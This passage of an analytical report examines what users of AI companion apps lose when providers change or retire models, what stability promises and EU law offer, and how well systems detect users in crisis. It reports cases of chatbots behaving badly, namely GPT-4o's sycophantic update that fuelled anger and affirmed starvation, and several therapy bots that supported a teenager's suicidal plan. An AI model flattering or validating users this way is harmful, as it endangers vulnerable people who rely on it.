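A provider that rents its model also has to watch for unannounced changes by its supplier. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending hourly requests to 189 rented model services for over four months and recording the probabilities for a single word or word fragment. It reports 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames change detection as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same one, and aims to make frequent checks cheap. Lantern can use such an alarm to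 decide when to rerun the persona test, though the alarm doesn't show whether Wren's character has changed. Any stability Lantern promises users therefore depends partly on its contract with the supplier.

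## What do users lose when a companion changes or disappears?

Lantern's test can show that a new version of Wren is less warm, but not what someone who talks to her every night loses as a result. The evidence on this loss comes from real disruptions, which are provider changes that alter, restrict or end a user's existing relationship with a companion. Researchers have looked closely at three. Replika stopped offering one kind of conversation, Soulmate shut down, and ChatGPT dropped a model while the rest of the service continued.

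### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Reddit moderators began posting links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

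De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Total posting also quadrupled, so the share of negative posts rose less steeply, from about a quarter to 38%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different update in June 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but these made up only 0.65% of posts after the change, and five times as many posts in that period mentioned refunds.

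The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for the companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, so they seem to have meant more than disappointment by mourning. But people don't always predict their own grief well, and these were keen users recruited through Replika's official channels.

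Two experiments help show what people lose. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update that left their companion cold and uninterested in them. Their mourning averaged 51, against 8 among people who imagined an update that changed nothing. The option to go back to the old companion lowered it to 39. In the other experiment, 302 users imagined various improvements. When an update let the companion love more than 600 other users at the same time, mourning averaged 40, against 14 with no change, although participants agreed that the app had become more capable. De Freitas and colleagues attribute both results to what they call identity discontinuity, the sense that something else has replaced the original companion.

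### Soulmate, September 2023

Soulmate's users had about a week's notice before the service closed and they lost their companions. Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 of them around that time. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), most experienced the loss as complex and emotional, often called it a death, literally or metaphorically, and tried to recreate the companion on another service.

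How people coped depended on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes Banks's finding that some users regarded the persona as portable and tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while others thought it existed only in that app and mourned its death as irreversible. The finding comes from 58 people who chose to write about their loss, so it can't show how common either reaction was.

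### GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, notes that a large proportion of users praised the new model as more capable, while others grieved. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Some users planned a last day with their companions. Comparing the two withdrawals could test whether notice helps, but the studies of users' reactions described here all concern the first.

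Lai collected 1,482 English posts from X that used #keep4o, the hashtag of a campaign to save GPT-4o, between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Nearly 60% fitted none of the study's ten categories. Even in this campaign, most posts didn't describe a lost relationship, and many users were objecting to the loss of choice.

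The proportion also varies with language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the sample was small and nearly all from X, so the gap could also reflect who was posting there.

A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues compared Replika and ChatGPT using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Replika's starting figure is about half the figure in the earlier study, which shows how much these numbers depend on how researchers select and classify posts. Among posts that expressed losing an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum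 also mentioned mental health.

### Thirty disruptions compared

A single case can't show which features of a disruption harm users, so Do and colleagues searched for disruptions at widely used apps and at services that had shut down. They found 30 on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and sorted the disruptions into six types by what had changed.

| What changed | Events | Example | Events with high relational discontinuity |
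|---|---|---|---|
| A companion, model or whole service disappeared | 11 | Soulmate's closure | 11 |
| A different model behind the companion | 4 | Character.AI's move to a model called PipSqueak 2 | 1 |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play | 1 |
| Less time, fewer messages or a shorter history | 7 | Chai's test of showing only 14 days of chat | 4 |
| A narrower range of conversation | 5 | ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive messages | 5 |
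| One way of reaching the companion disappeared | 2 | The removal of SpicyChat's iPhone app | 0 |

Providers made 15 of these changes, or half, for safety or regulatory reasons, 11 for commercial reasons and 5 during technical development. One change is counted under two reasons.

The researchers also rated each event high or low on four risk factors. Relational discontinuity was high in the 22 events where users lost something they had relied on to carry on the relationship. Population vulnerability was high in the 9 events that directly affected groups such as children or people with mental health conditions. Communication deficit was high in the 20 events where the provider didn't adequately explain the change beforehand. Transition-support deficit was high in the 22 events where the provider offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or continued access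 to the old model.

### What happened in the forums

Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough Reddit activity for Do and colleagues to measure the reaction. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. They used language classifiers to estimate the share of each day's posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They also used a word list to score how emotionally intense the language of grief was and how positive or negative it was.

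An interrupted time-series model then estimates what would have happened without the disruption. It extends each forum's earlier trend past the date of the change and adjusts it using three unrelated forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for anything else that might have upset people that week. The gap between this forecast and the actual posts on the day of the change is the immediate effect, and any later change in the trend shows whether the effect fades or grows. The model analyses all 19 events together, which pulls the estimates for events with noisy data towards the pattern of the rest. It also estimates how the effect differs between events rated high and low on each risk factor.

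The results are changes in odds. The odds of a signal are the number of posts with it divided by the number without it. The ranges below are 95% intervals, converted to percentages.

| Immediate change | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Average event** | | |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| **Extra effect of high relational discontinuity** | | |
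| Suicidal expression | +45.6% | 10% to 91% |
| Loneliness | +35.2% | 3% to 77% |
| Stress | +12.3% | −1% to 28% |
| Depression | +9.7% | −1% to 21% |
| **Extra effect of no transition support** | | |
| Loneliness | +49.2% | 7% to 108% |
| Depression | +7.7% | −3% to 19% |

If the classifier flagged 10% of a forum's posts as suicidal before an average event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 11%. The extra effects are larger but very uncertain. The one for suicidal expression could plausibly be anything from a rise of a tenth to nearly a doubling. Some intervals include zero because the researchers selected results by a different rule, which allows about 5% of the selected effects to point in the wrong direction.

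Grief language also became more intense after an average event, by 0.23 standard deviations, though that interval includes zero too. Oddly, it was more positive after events with high relational discontinuity. People saying goodbye often write fondly about what they have lost, which a word list would probably score as positive.

### How far to trust these estimates

The way Do and colleagues selected events probably exaggerates the average. They included a change only if users lost access to the companion completely or there was a documented negative reaction. The sample therefore leaves out updates that users accepted quietly, so the average describes disruptions that people noticed and mostly hated, and would poorly predict the effect of a routine update.

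The same rule may make relational discontinuity look less important than it is, because minor changes got into the sample only if they caused a backlash. The coding may have a similar effect, because a change in the companion's manner counts as low discontinuity if the same model and features remain available. Three of the four changes of model received that rating. Yet the Replika researchers' experiment suggests that coldness alone is enough to make people feel they have lost someone.

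The classifiers are a more serious weakness. Earlier researchers trained the mental health classifiers on forums about specific conditions, such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, and reported about 90% accuracy. If 2 posts in 100 express suicidal thoughts, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will flag about 12, and about 10 of those will be mistakes. People whose companion has just disappeared also write a lot about death and not being able to go on, and some of that will be about the companion. When the Replika researchers read 100 posts about apparently serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's struggles, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

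The figures also track posts across whole forums rather than changes in individual users. A disruption can bring in upset users who rarely post, so the share of distressed posts may rise even if no regular contributor feels worse. Such a rise still indicates that people are upset, but it doesn't show that any of them became ill.

Nineteen events is a small sample for separating the effects of four risk factors, especially since most providers gave neither good notice nor practical help, so one or two unusual closures could account for much of a result. The study found no reliable extra effect for vulnerable groups, but this is weak evidence that children cope as well as adults, because several of the services for these groups had few users on Reddit or users too young to post there. Embodied, for example, made its robot Moxie for children aged five to ten.

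### Does a warning soften the loss?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning from other differences between closures. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ended people's immersive interactions with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. Those who got a warning felt less loss, by 1.55 standard deviations among people who had felt a strong social connection with the AI and 0.81 among the others. Both are large effects. The warning did no commercial harm in the short term.

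Do and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Events without adequate communication had no reliably larger immediate effect, though depression in those forums then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to the others, with an interval that again includes zero. The two results may be compatible. The Reddit study counted Soulmate's single week as adequate notice, so it didn't compare generous warning with none. Notice also spreads distress over the days before a closure, and if the model measures the effect from the closing day, its baseline includes some of that distress.

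The experiment is the stronger evidence that a warning helps at the moment of parting. But it tested the end of an interaction, not of a relationship lasting several years, and someone given a month's notice of a real closure might spend that month dreading it.

### Who is hurt, how badly and for how long

Most people who lose access to a chatbot for a while are probably fine. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The people who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely and spent more time with others. However, 84% of participants mainly used AI for productivity, and all of them knew they could go back to using it.

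The users most at risk are those who have a close relationship with their companion. De Freitas and colleagues found that surveyed users with a romantic companion or a lifetime subscription felt closer to their companion than other users did. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied discussions in five companion forums and found that reactions also depended on who or what users blamed for the ending, whether it seemed final, how much control they felt they had and how human they considered the companion. It isn't clear how far isolation or earlier mental illness explains the worst reactions. De Freitas told Boles that he suspects both users' circumstances and the apps' design contribute.

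Some users feel real distress, which occasionally includes talk of suicide, but none of these studies measured diagnoses, self-harm or deaths. Psychologists disagree about what to call the bond. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review that concluded that the 12 studies it examined fall short of showing true psychological attachment. An abrupt change will upset people whether or not their bond counts as attachment.

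The sharpest reaction seems to last for weeks. In the Replika forums, negative posts were still unusually common when the data ended, nearly a month later. In the cross-platform study, the average rise in stress faded at a rate that would erase it in about 15 days. The extra loneliness after events without transition support would disappear in about 10 days. These figures are rough, and a forum also becomes calmer when its unhappiest members leave.

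Some people take longer. On 15 July 2026, the day new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect, at least two Chinese platforms removed the personas that users had created. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover, gone this summer"), 姜 (2026) describes a restaurant owner who knew the date in advance but never had time to think about it. Her last message, telling her companion to wait for her to come home, failed to send. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while preparing food, and at night she reread their old conversations until she fell asleep. She had told nobody about the relationship.

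## What could a stability guarantee promise, and when should safety override it?

Warnings and practical help can soften the loss of a companion, but a provider could promise much more. The table lists possible promises roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is only rough because an exported file survives the provider's collapse, while a pinned version (one the user can keep using after a newer release) doesn't.

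| Promise | How a provider builds it | Main cost | What it can't preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Staff record each edit to the model, prompt, filters and router | Staff time | Anything, since it only explains changes |
| Advance notice | A fixed wait between announcing a change and making it | Running the old version for longer | The companion after that date |
| Trial period with return | Both versions stay available, with a switch between them | Two versions running at once | The old version after the trial |
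| Version pinning for a fixed term | Frozen copies of the model, prompt, filters and settings | Hardware and testing for every version | The companion after the term |
| Export of memory and persona settings | A file of chats, stored facts and the character description | Some engineering and security work | The model's way of talking |
| Support on closure | Refunds, a farewell period and staff to help | Money set aside in advance | The companion itself |
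| Release of the model, or a local version | Published weights and code, or a program that runs at home | Legal rights, preparation and lost trade secrets | Later safety fixes, and any part the provider rents |

### Change logs and notice

Keeping a change log takes so little effort that any provider could do it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records at least four changes to the style of ChatGPT's everyday model between 22 January and 16 March 2026. One edited the system prompt and made the model more conversational. Another cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hooks that companion apps use to stop people logging off. Users would probably welcome that change, but they learned of it only when it took effect.

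A log also covers only the changes a provider knows about. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced one model's thinking time at a particular setting, and took more than three weeks to correct and record the mistake.

Notice gives people time to prepare if it's long enough. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. People who had confided in GPT-4o for a year had seven weeks less notice than companies that had built tools on it. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users 30 days' notice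 for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

Developers who rent models usually get longer notice. OpenAI promises them at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for the remaining fixed versions of GPT-4o, which looks like half the stated minimum unless OpenAI counts them as specialised or had a safety reason. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, and Anthropic is giving exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5.

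These periods limit what a companion provider can promise. If Lantern rents Wren's model on 60 days' notice and needs 30 days to choose and test a replacement, it can give users 30 days to try the new Wren before the old model is retired, but it can't safely promise 90. The supplier can also change its notice policy. In summer 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised as much notice as reasonably possible when safety forced an early retirement, but that sentence was gone by November.

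### Going back to an old version, or staying on it

A trial period helps because people can't judge a new companion from an announcement. After Character.AI moved to PipSqueak 2, many users in its feedback thread preferred earlier models, as Do and colleagues note. OpenAI kept GPT-5 in a menu of older models for three months after releasing GPT-5.1, according to PhoneArena's *OpenAI has learned from its mistakes*. Such a promise is only useful if people can select the older model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a paying user complained that a model was missing despite a promise of 90 days' access. Nobody in the thread had confirmed the cause.

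A provider also has to decide what happens to memories from the trial. If Lantern restores a complete copy of the old Wren, she loses everything the user told her in the meantime. Knox and colleagues also worry that people who can reset a companion to an earlier state might do so after every quarrel instead of learning to repair a relationship. Lantern can mostly avoid both problems by restoring the old model and prompt but keeping the memories.

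Pinning is harder because the provider has to keep each old version running. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with their number. A little-used version is expensive per person because it needs its own hardware however few people talk to it. Suppose the old Wren needs one rented machine at £2 an hour, or about £1,460 a month. The hardware costs Lantern £2.92 per user if 500 people use that version, but £29.20 if only 50 do, nearly three times the £9.99 subscription. Lantern must also repeat its tests on every pinned version whenever it changes a filter or the memory store.

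When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited low demand, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because only paying users could choose the model. Still, it suggests that keeping an old model available to everyone who wants it would affect few people. Limiting this to a fixed term and requiring a minimum number of users might keep the cost manageable.

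A stability guarantee has to cover more than a model's name. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, points out that OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o inside ChatGPT and offered developers a version that followed those updates. OpenAI withdrew that version on 17 February 2026 without publishing a fixed copy. A user who then moved her companion to the newest fixed version of GPT-4o got one from November 2024, which could behave quite differently.

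Providers that rely on another company's models face similar trouble. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires their base models, and from 6 January 2027 its existing customers can't create new ones through its self-serve platform. After that, a provider that had trained Wren's manner into such a model couldn't use the platform to repeat the training on a successor. Newer Claude models also reject custom values for temperature, a setting that controls how varied replies are, so a provider that used it to make Wren livelier would need another method.

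Anthropic gives developers something close to a fixed term. For each current model, it lists a tentative date before which it doesn't expect to retire the model, typically a year after release. It has also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a retired model back, but doesn't give users access to it in the meantime. One exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic kept available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, without committing to do the same for other models (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

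### Leaving with something

When a company does retire the old version, an export lets users take their record of the relationship elsewhere. Inflection gave users of its chatbot Pi tools to export their conversations when it turned to business products. However, Knox and colleagues note that the lack of standards for moving data between apps makes it hard to rebuild a companion on another service. A useful export would need to include the character description and stored memories in a form other apps can read, because thousands of pages of chat won't fit into a model's input. It should leave out private information about other people where possible.

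Even a perfect file can't carry the model's habits of speech, and neither can moving the conversation itself to a new model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically continued existing conversations on newer models. *What to expect when models change* tells users that past conversations can carry over, although the tone may change. Keeping the conversation preserves useful context, but a user who opened an old chat might not realise that a different model was answering.

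Support on closure matters most when a company runs out of money and is least able to pay for it. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to maintain the necessary infrastructure, or a contractual duty to publish the code. Lantern could pay into a protected fund that covers a month of servers, refunds and staff after it stops trading. This would give people time to download their chats and say goodbye, which the Chinese restaurant owner never managed to do.

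When Embodied wound down the cloud service behind its robot Moxie, it introduced OpenMoxie, a community project intended to preserve the robot's basic functions. Such a release probably can't offer more than that if the original depended on a large rented model. A provider that owns its model could publish the weights, but then anyone could remove the safety filters, and the provider could no longer fix faults. Release is therefore a reasonable last resort for a harmless companion, but a poor option for one the provider withdrew because it was dangerous.

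### What European law gives a user

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) limits changes to digital services supplied under a continuing contract. A trader may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to the standard that the contract and the directive require, but only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The change must cost the consumer nothing extra, and the trader must explain it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice on a durable medium, such as email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later.

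Suppose Wren's user lives in Dublin. Lantern replaces the model overnight to save money and tells nobody, and the next morning Wren is curt. The contract allows changes "to improve the service", so a court would have to decide whether saving money counts as improving the service and whether the contract's stated reason is valid. Lantern is in breach either way because it didn't tell the user.

The user's right to leave depends on whether the harm is more than minor. Lantern could argue that Wren still answers, remembers her and costs the same. She could reply that Lantern sells warmth, so losing it affects the main thing she pays for. She seems to have the better argument, and a before-and-after test of Wren's personality would help her prove it. If Lantern doesn't tell her about the change until three weeks later, her 30 days to leave start then.

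The right to end the contract does little for someone who wants her companion back. An exception to that right may be more useful to her. The right doesn't apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the unmodified service, in proper working order, at no extra cost. This gives providers a reason to offer a free return to the old version.

Under Article 22, contract terms that remove these protections don't bind a consumer who agreed to them before the trader told her about the change. But Article 19 covers changes that a trader makes, so it wouldn't obviously cover drift during a long conversation, and it does little for users when a service closes completely. The European Union also intended to harmonise the rules on modification fully, which leaves member states little room to require a longer notice period for companions, so a stronger right would probably have to come from EU law.

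### When the old persona is the dangerous one

A guarantee that let users keep any version of a companion could force a provider to keep a harmful one available. This conflict between stability and safety is real but smaller than it first appears. Do and colleagues attribute half of their 30 disruptions to safety or regulation, but that category includes copyright claims against Character.AI's personas, app-store policies and a supplier's terms that cut off Janitor AI. Those may be good reasons to change a companion, but they aren't evidence that it was endangering anyone.

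GPT-4o's flattering update is the clearest case for acting quickly. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 with a log entry that described better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in technical subjects, but gave no indication of the flattery. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

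OpenAI began replacing the flattering model with the earlier version on 28 April. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If OpenAI had promised 30 days' notice of every change, without exception, it would have had to leave the flattering model in place for another month. Giving users a right to keep using that model would have been worse, because the people most taken in by the flattery might have been the most eager to keep it.

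This case was also easy because users had spent only three days with the update and OpenAI could return to a familiar version. The choice is harder when people have been used to a model's risky manner for a long time. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and Wu notes that OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over it. Yet when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it cited low use and better replacements. A moderate risk of dependence might justify retiring a model eventually, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4o on sale for six months after bringing it back, so it could presumably have given more than 15 days' notice.

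Some adults would knowingly choose a companion that flatters them, and a provider has little justification for stopping it from overpraising their poems. Endorsing starvation or a delusion is different, partly because the harm can impair the judgment the user needs to consent to it. The best response is to remove the dangerous behaviour and keep as much of the companion's manner as possible. This isn't always feasible, because a new instruction or filter can affect much more than the behaviour it targets.

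### The rerouting dispute

Rerouting is meant to limit the change to the conversations that need it. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test that could switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Willison quotes him as saying that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

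TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened, and quoted one who complained of "silent overrides". The Decoder pointed out that the trigger had widened from acute distress to emotional topics in general.

Sending one message to a different model is much less disruptive than replacing the model for everyone. There is a strong case for overriding a user's choice of model when she may be in immediate danger, since the newer models that Keeman and Keeman tested detected crises better than GPT-4o. The case is much weaker for ordinary sadness. If someone talks to a companion mainly about her feelings, a different model could end up answering most of her important messages, and she would effectively lose the companion she chose.

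In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and began sending it many of these messages. The company reported that the model now handled distress as well as the slower reasoning model did. The release note gave no figure for how often the router mistook ordinary emotion for distress, so users can't judge whether the disruption was proportionate.

Failing to tell a user that the system has switched models is harder to defend than the switch itself. Without a label, she has to suspect a switch before she can ask about it, whereas a small label on the reply would tell her at once. The best argument against a label is that someone in distress might feel the system had flagged her as a problem. Neutral wording, such as the name of the model that replied, would reduce that risk.

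Other safety changes are less urgent. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could promote isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, which companies renting its models can't override, so it could change a persona that Lantern had promised to keep. But because reliance builds over months, such a rule can wait a few weeks while providers warn their users.

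Safety can override a promise to delay a change or keep an old version, but it almost never justifies leaving the change unexplained. A provider can explain an emergency change the same day, even if it has to leave out details that would help people evade the fix.

### A sample clause

Lantern's terms could treat ordinary and urgent changes separately:

> We will email you at least 30 days before we change Wren's model, instructions or filters in a way that our tests suggest you would notice. You can return to the earlier version for 90 days at no extra cost, and keep your memories. If our supplier withdraws the model sooner, we will tell you the date within two days of learning it. We may change Wren without this notice if we have specific evidence that she is likely to contribute to serious harm, or if the law requires us to act sooner. We will change no more than we need to. Lower costs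 and low usage are not safety reasons. Within 24 hours of an urgent change, we will tell you what we changed, why, which conversations it affects and whether we expect to reverse it. If a different model answers you, the app will label the reply. Within 30 days of the urgent change, a reviewer who took no part in the decision will publish a summary of the evidence, and we will reverse any part of the change that the evidence doesn't support. After any change under this clause, you can download your chats, memories and settings, and speak to a member of our staff. You can also cancel within 60 days and get a refund for the unused part of your subscription.

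In the EU, notifying users only after a change might breach Article 19, because it has no express exception for safety. Lantern could argue that it had to fix the companion, since one that endorses starvation falls short of what the contract requires. It could also argue that a few hours' notice is reasonable in an emergency. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and lawmakers could settle the question with a narrow exception that still required companies to explain the change promptly.

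The clause might also make a provider slower to make urgent changes, since each one could lead to refunds and would require a published account of the fault, which injured users could use in court. A statute could reduce this deterrent by not treating a prompt fix as an admission of liability. Removing the duty to publish would be a mistake, because a provider could then call any unpopular change a safety measure and nobody could check.

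Under this clause, OpenAI could have reversed the flattering update at once, provided it told users within a day. It could also have rerouted messages that showed acute distress if it labeled each reply, but it would have needed specific evidence to reroute messages on emotional topics in general. Retiring GPT-4o on 15 days' notice, for the reasons OpenAI gave, would have breached the clause. Luka could have complied immediately with the 2023 Italian order, but it would have needed evidence of serious harm or 30 days' notice to remove erotic role-play for adults in other countries.

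## How reliably does a companion recognise a user in crisis?

A provider can't bring in human help until its system detects that a user is in danger. The companion's model may detect this while generating a reply and include words of concern. Separate software may also scan the conversation and raise an alert, which the provider needs if it wants to do more than change the reply. Outside researchers have tested the replies many times, but they rarely see the alerts.

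### How often users show signs of suicidal thinking

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

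To get these numbers, OpenAI defined worrying conversations in detail, had clinicians review the definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in ChatGPT's traffic. It warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved, and it published no error rate for the system that flags conversations. Even expert judgement is a rough measure, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in this work agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

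The 0.15% figure leaves out anyone who only hinted at suicide. It is also an average over everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet. The share among people who confide in a companion every night is probably higher, though OpenAI's figures can't show by how much.

### Ways to detect danger, and what they miss

The simplest detector is a keyword rule, which raises an alert when a message contains a listed phrase. It takes little computing power and is easy to check, but it will flag song lyrics and miss indirect statements. Language models can miss indirect statements too. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posing as troubled teenagers tested ten therapy and companion bots. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when the teenager was a girl with depression who planned to join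 her AI friends "in eternity", three bots supported the idea.

A message classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled examples to score how dangerous each message looks. It can catch paraphrases that a keyword list would miss, but it scores each message without the rest of the conversation. If Wren's user asks for help with a letter to her sister, the request is usually harmless, but it is alarming if she has spent the evening saying goodbye. OpenAI has also acknowledged that a classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content it should have blocked.

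A model that reads the whole conversation can connect warning signs that appear far apart, such as a letter and goodbyes, but it costs more to run and has to distinguish fiction from what users mean. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had to revise their detector many times before it could make this distinction in roleplay. Companion apps face this problem constantly, because much of what their users write is roleplay. A crisis is even harder to recognise when the user is delusional. The user may describe death calmly, as a mission or a passage to somewhere better, and a model that has gone along with the story for weeks may treat this as more of the same story.

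Some people get worse so slowly that no single conversation looks alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant on suicide and self-harm risk across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39%, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note about suicide could make a companion wary of someone who was never at risk.

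Even the leading models are still weak at recognising risk that is subtle or develops slowly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported on a test by the company Mpathic, in which trained psychologists held long conversations with chatbots. Mpathic has a commercial interest in finding this problem because it sells advice on it to the leading AI companies.

### Why most alerts are wrong

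Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if few users are in danger. Suppose Lantern has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. It therefore flags 1,425 people correctly and misses 75. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. About one in eight of its 11,410 alerts is correct.

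In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

share of alerts that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The specificity matters most here, as the table shows for the same million users and the same 95% sensitivity.

| Specificity | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,425 | 49,925 | 2.8% |
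| 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,425 | 999 | 58.8% |
| 99.99% | 1,425 | 100 | 93.5% |

By contrast, raising the sensitivity to a perfect 100% while leaving the specificity at 99% would lift the share only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

The result also depends on the 0.15% figure, which came from an imperfect detector. If OpenAI counted only the users its system flagged, the system's specificity must be at least 99.85%, since otherwise false alarms alone would have exceeded the total. If OpenAI corrected the count for errors, the specificity could be lower. If Lantern's users were ten times as likely to be at risk as ChatGPT's, 59% of the flags from the detector with 99% specificity would be correct.

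This arithmetic assumes one decision per user per week. A classifier that checks every message has many more chances to be wrong. If someone sends 50 harmless messages and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The true figure would be lower because real errors tend to cluster around the same people and subjects. Even so, a message classifier with 99% specificity would overwhelm any staff who had to read its alerts.

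Much higher specificity is possible. Moore and colleagues ran a language model over 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It flagged 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers read all 81 and agreed with 69. If users wrote about half of the messages, twelve false alarms imply a specificity above 99.99%. However, the researchers had set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and nobody read all the unflagged messages to count what the model missed. The model did worse with violent thoughts, where only 82 of its 133 flags were right.

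Whether one correct alert in eight is good enough depends on what an alert triggers. Showing a helpline number to eight people to reach the one in crisis does very little harm, while sending the police to eight homes could do serious harm.

### How companion apps respond

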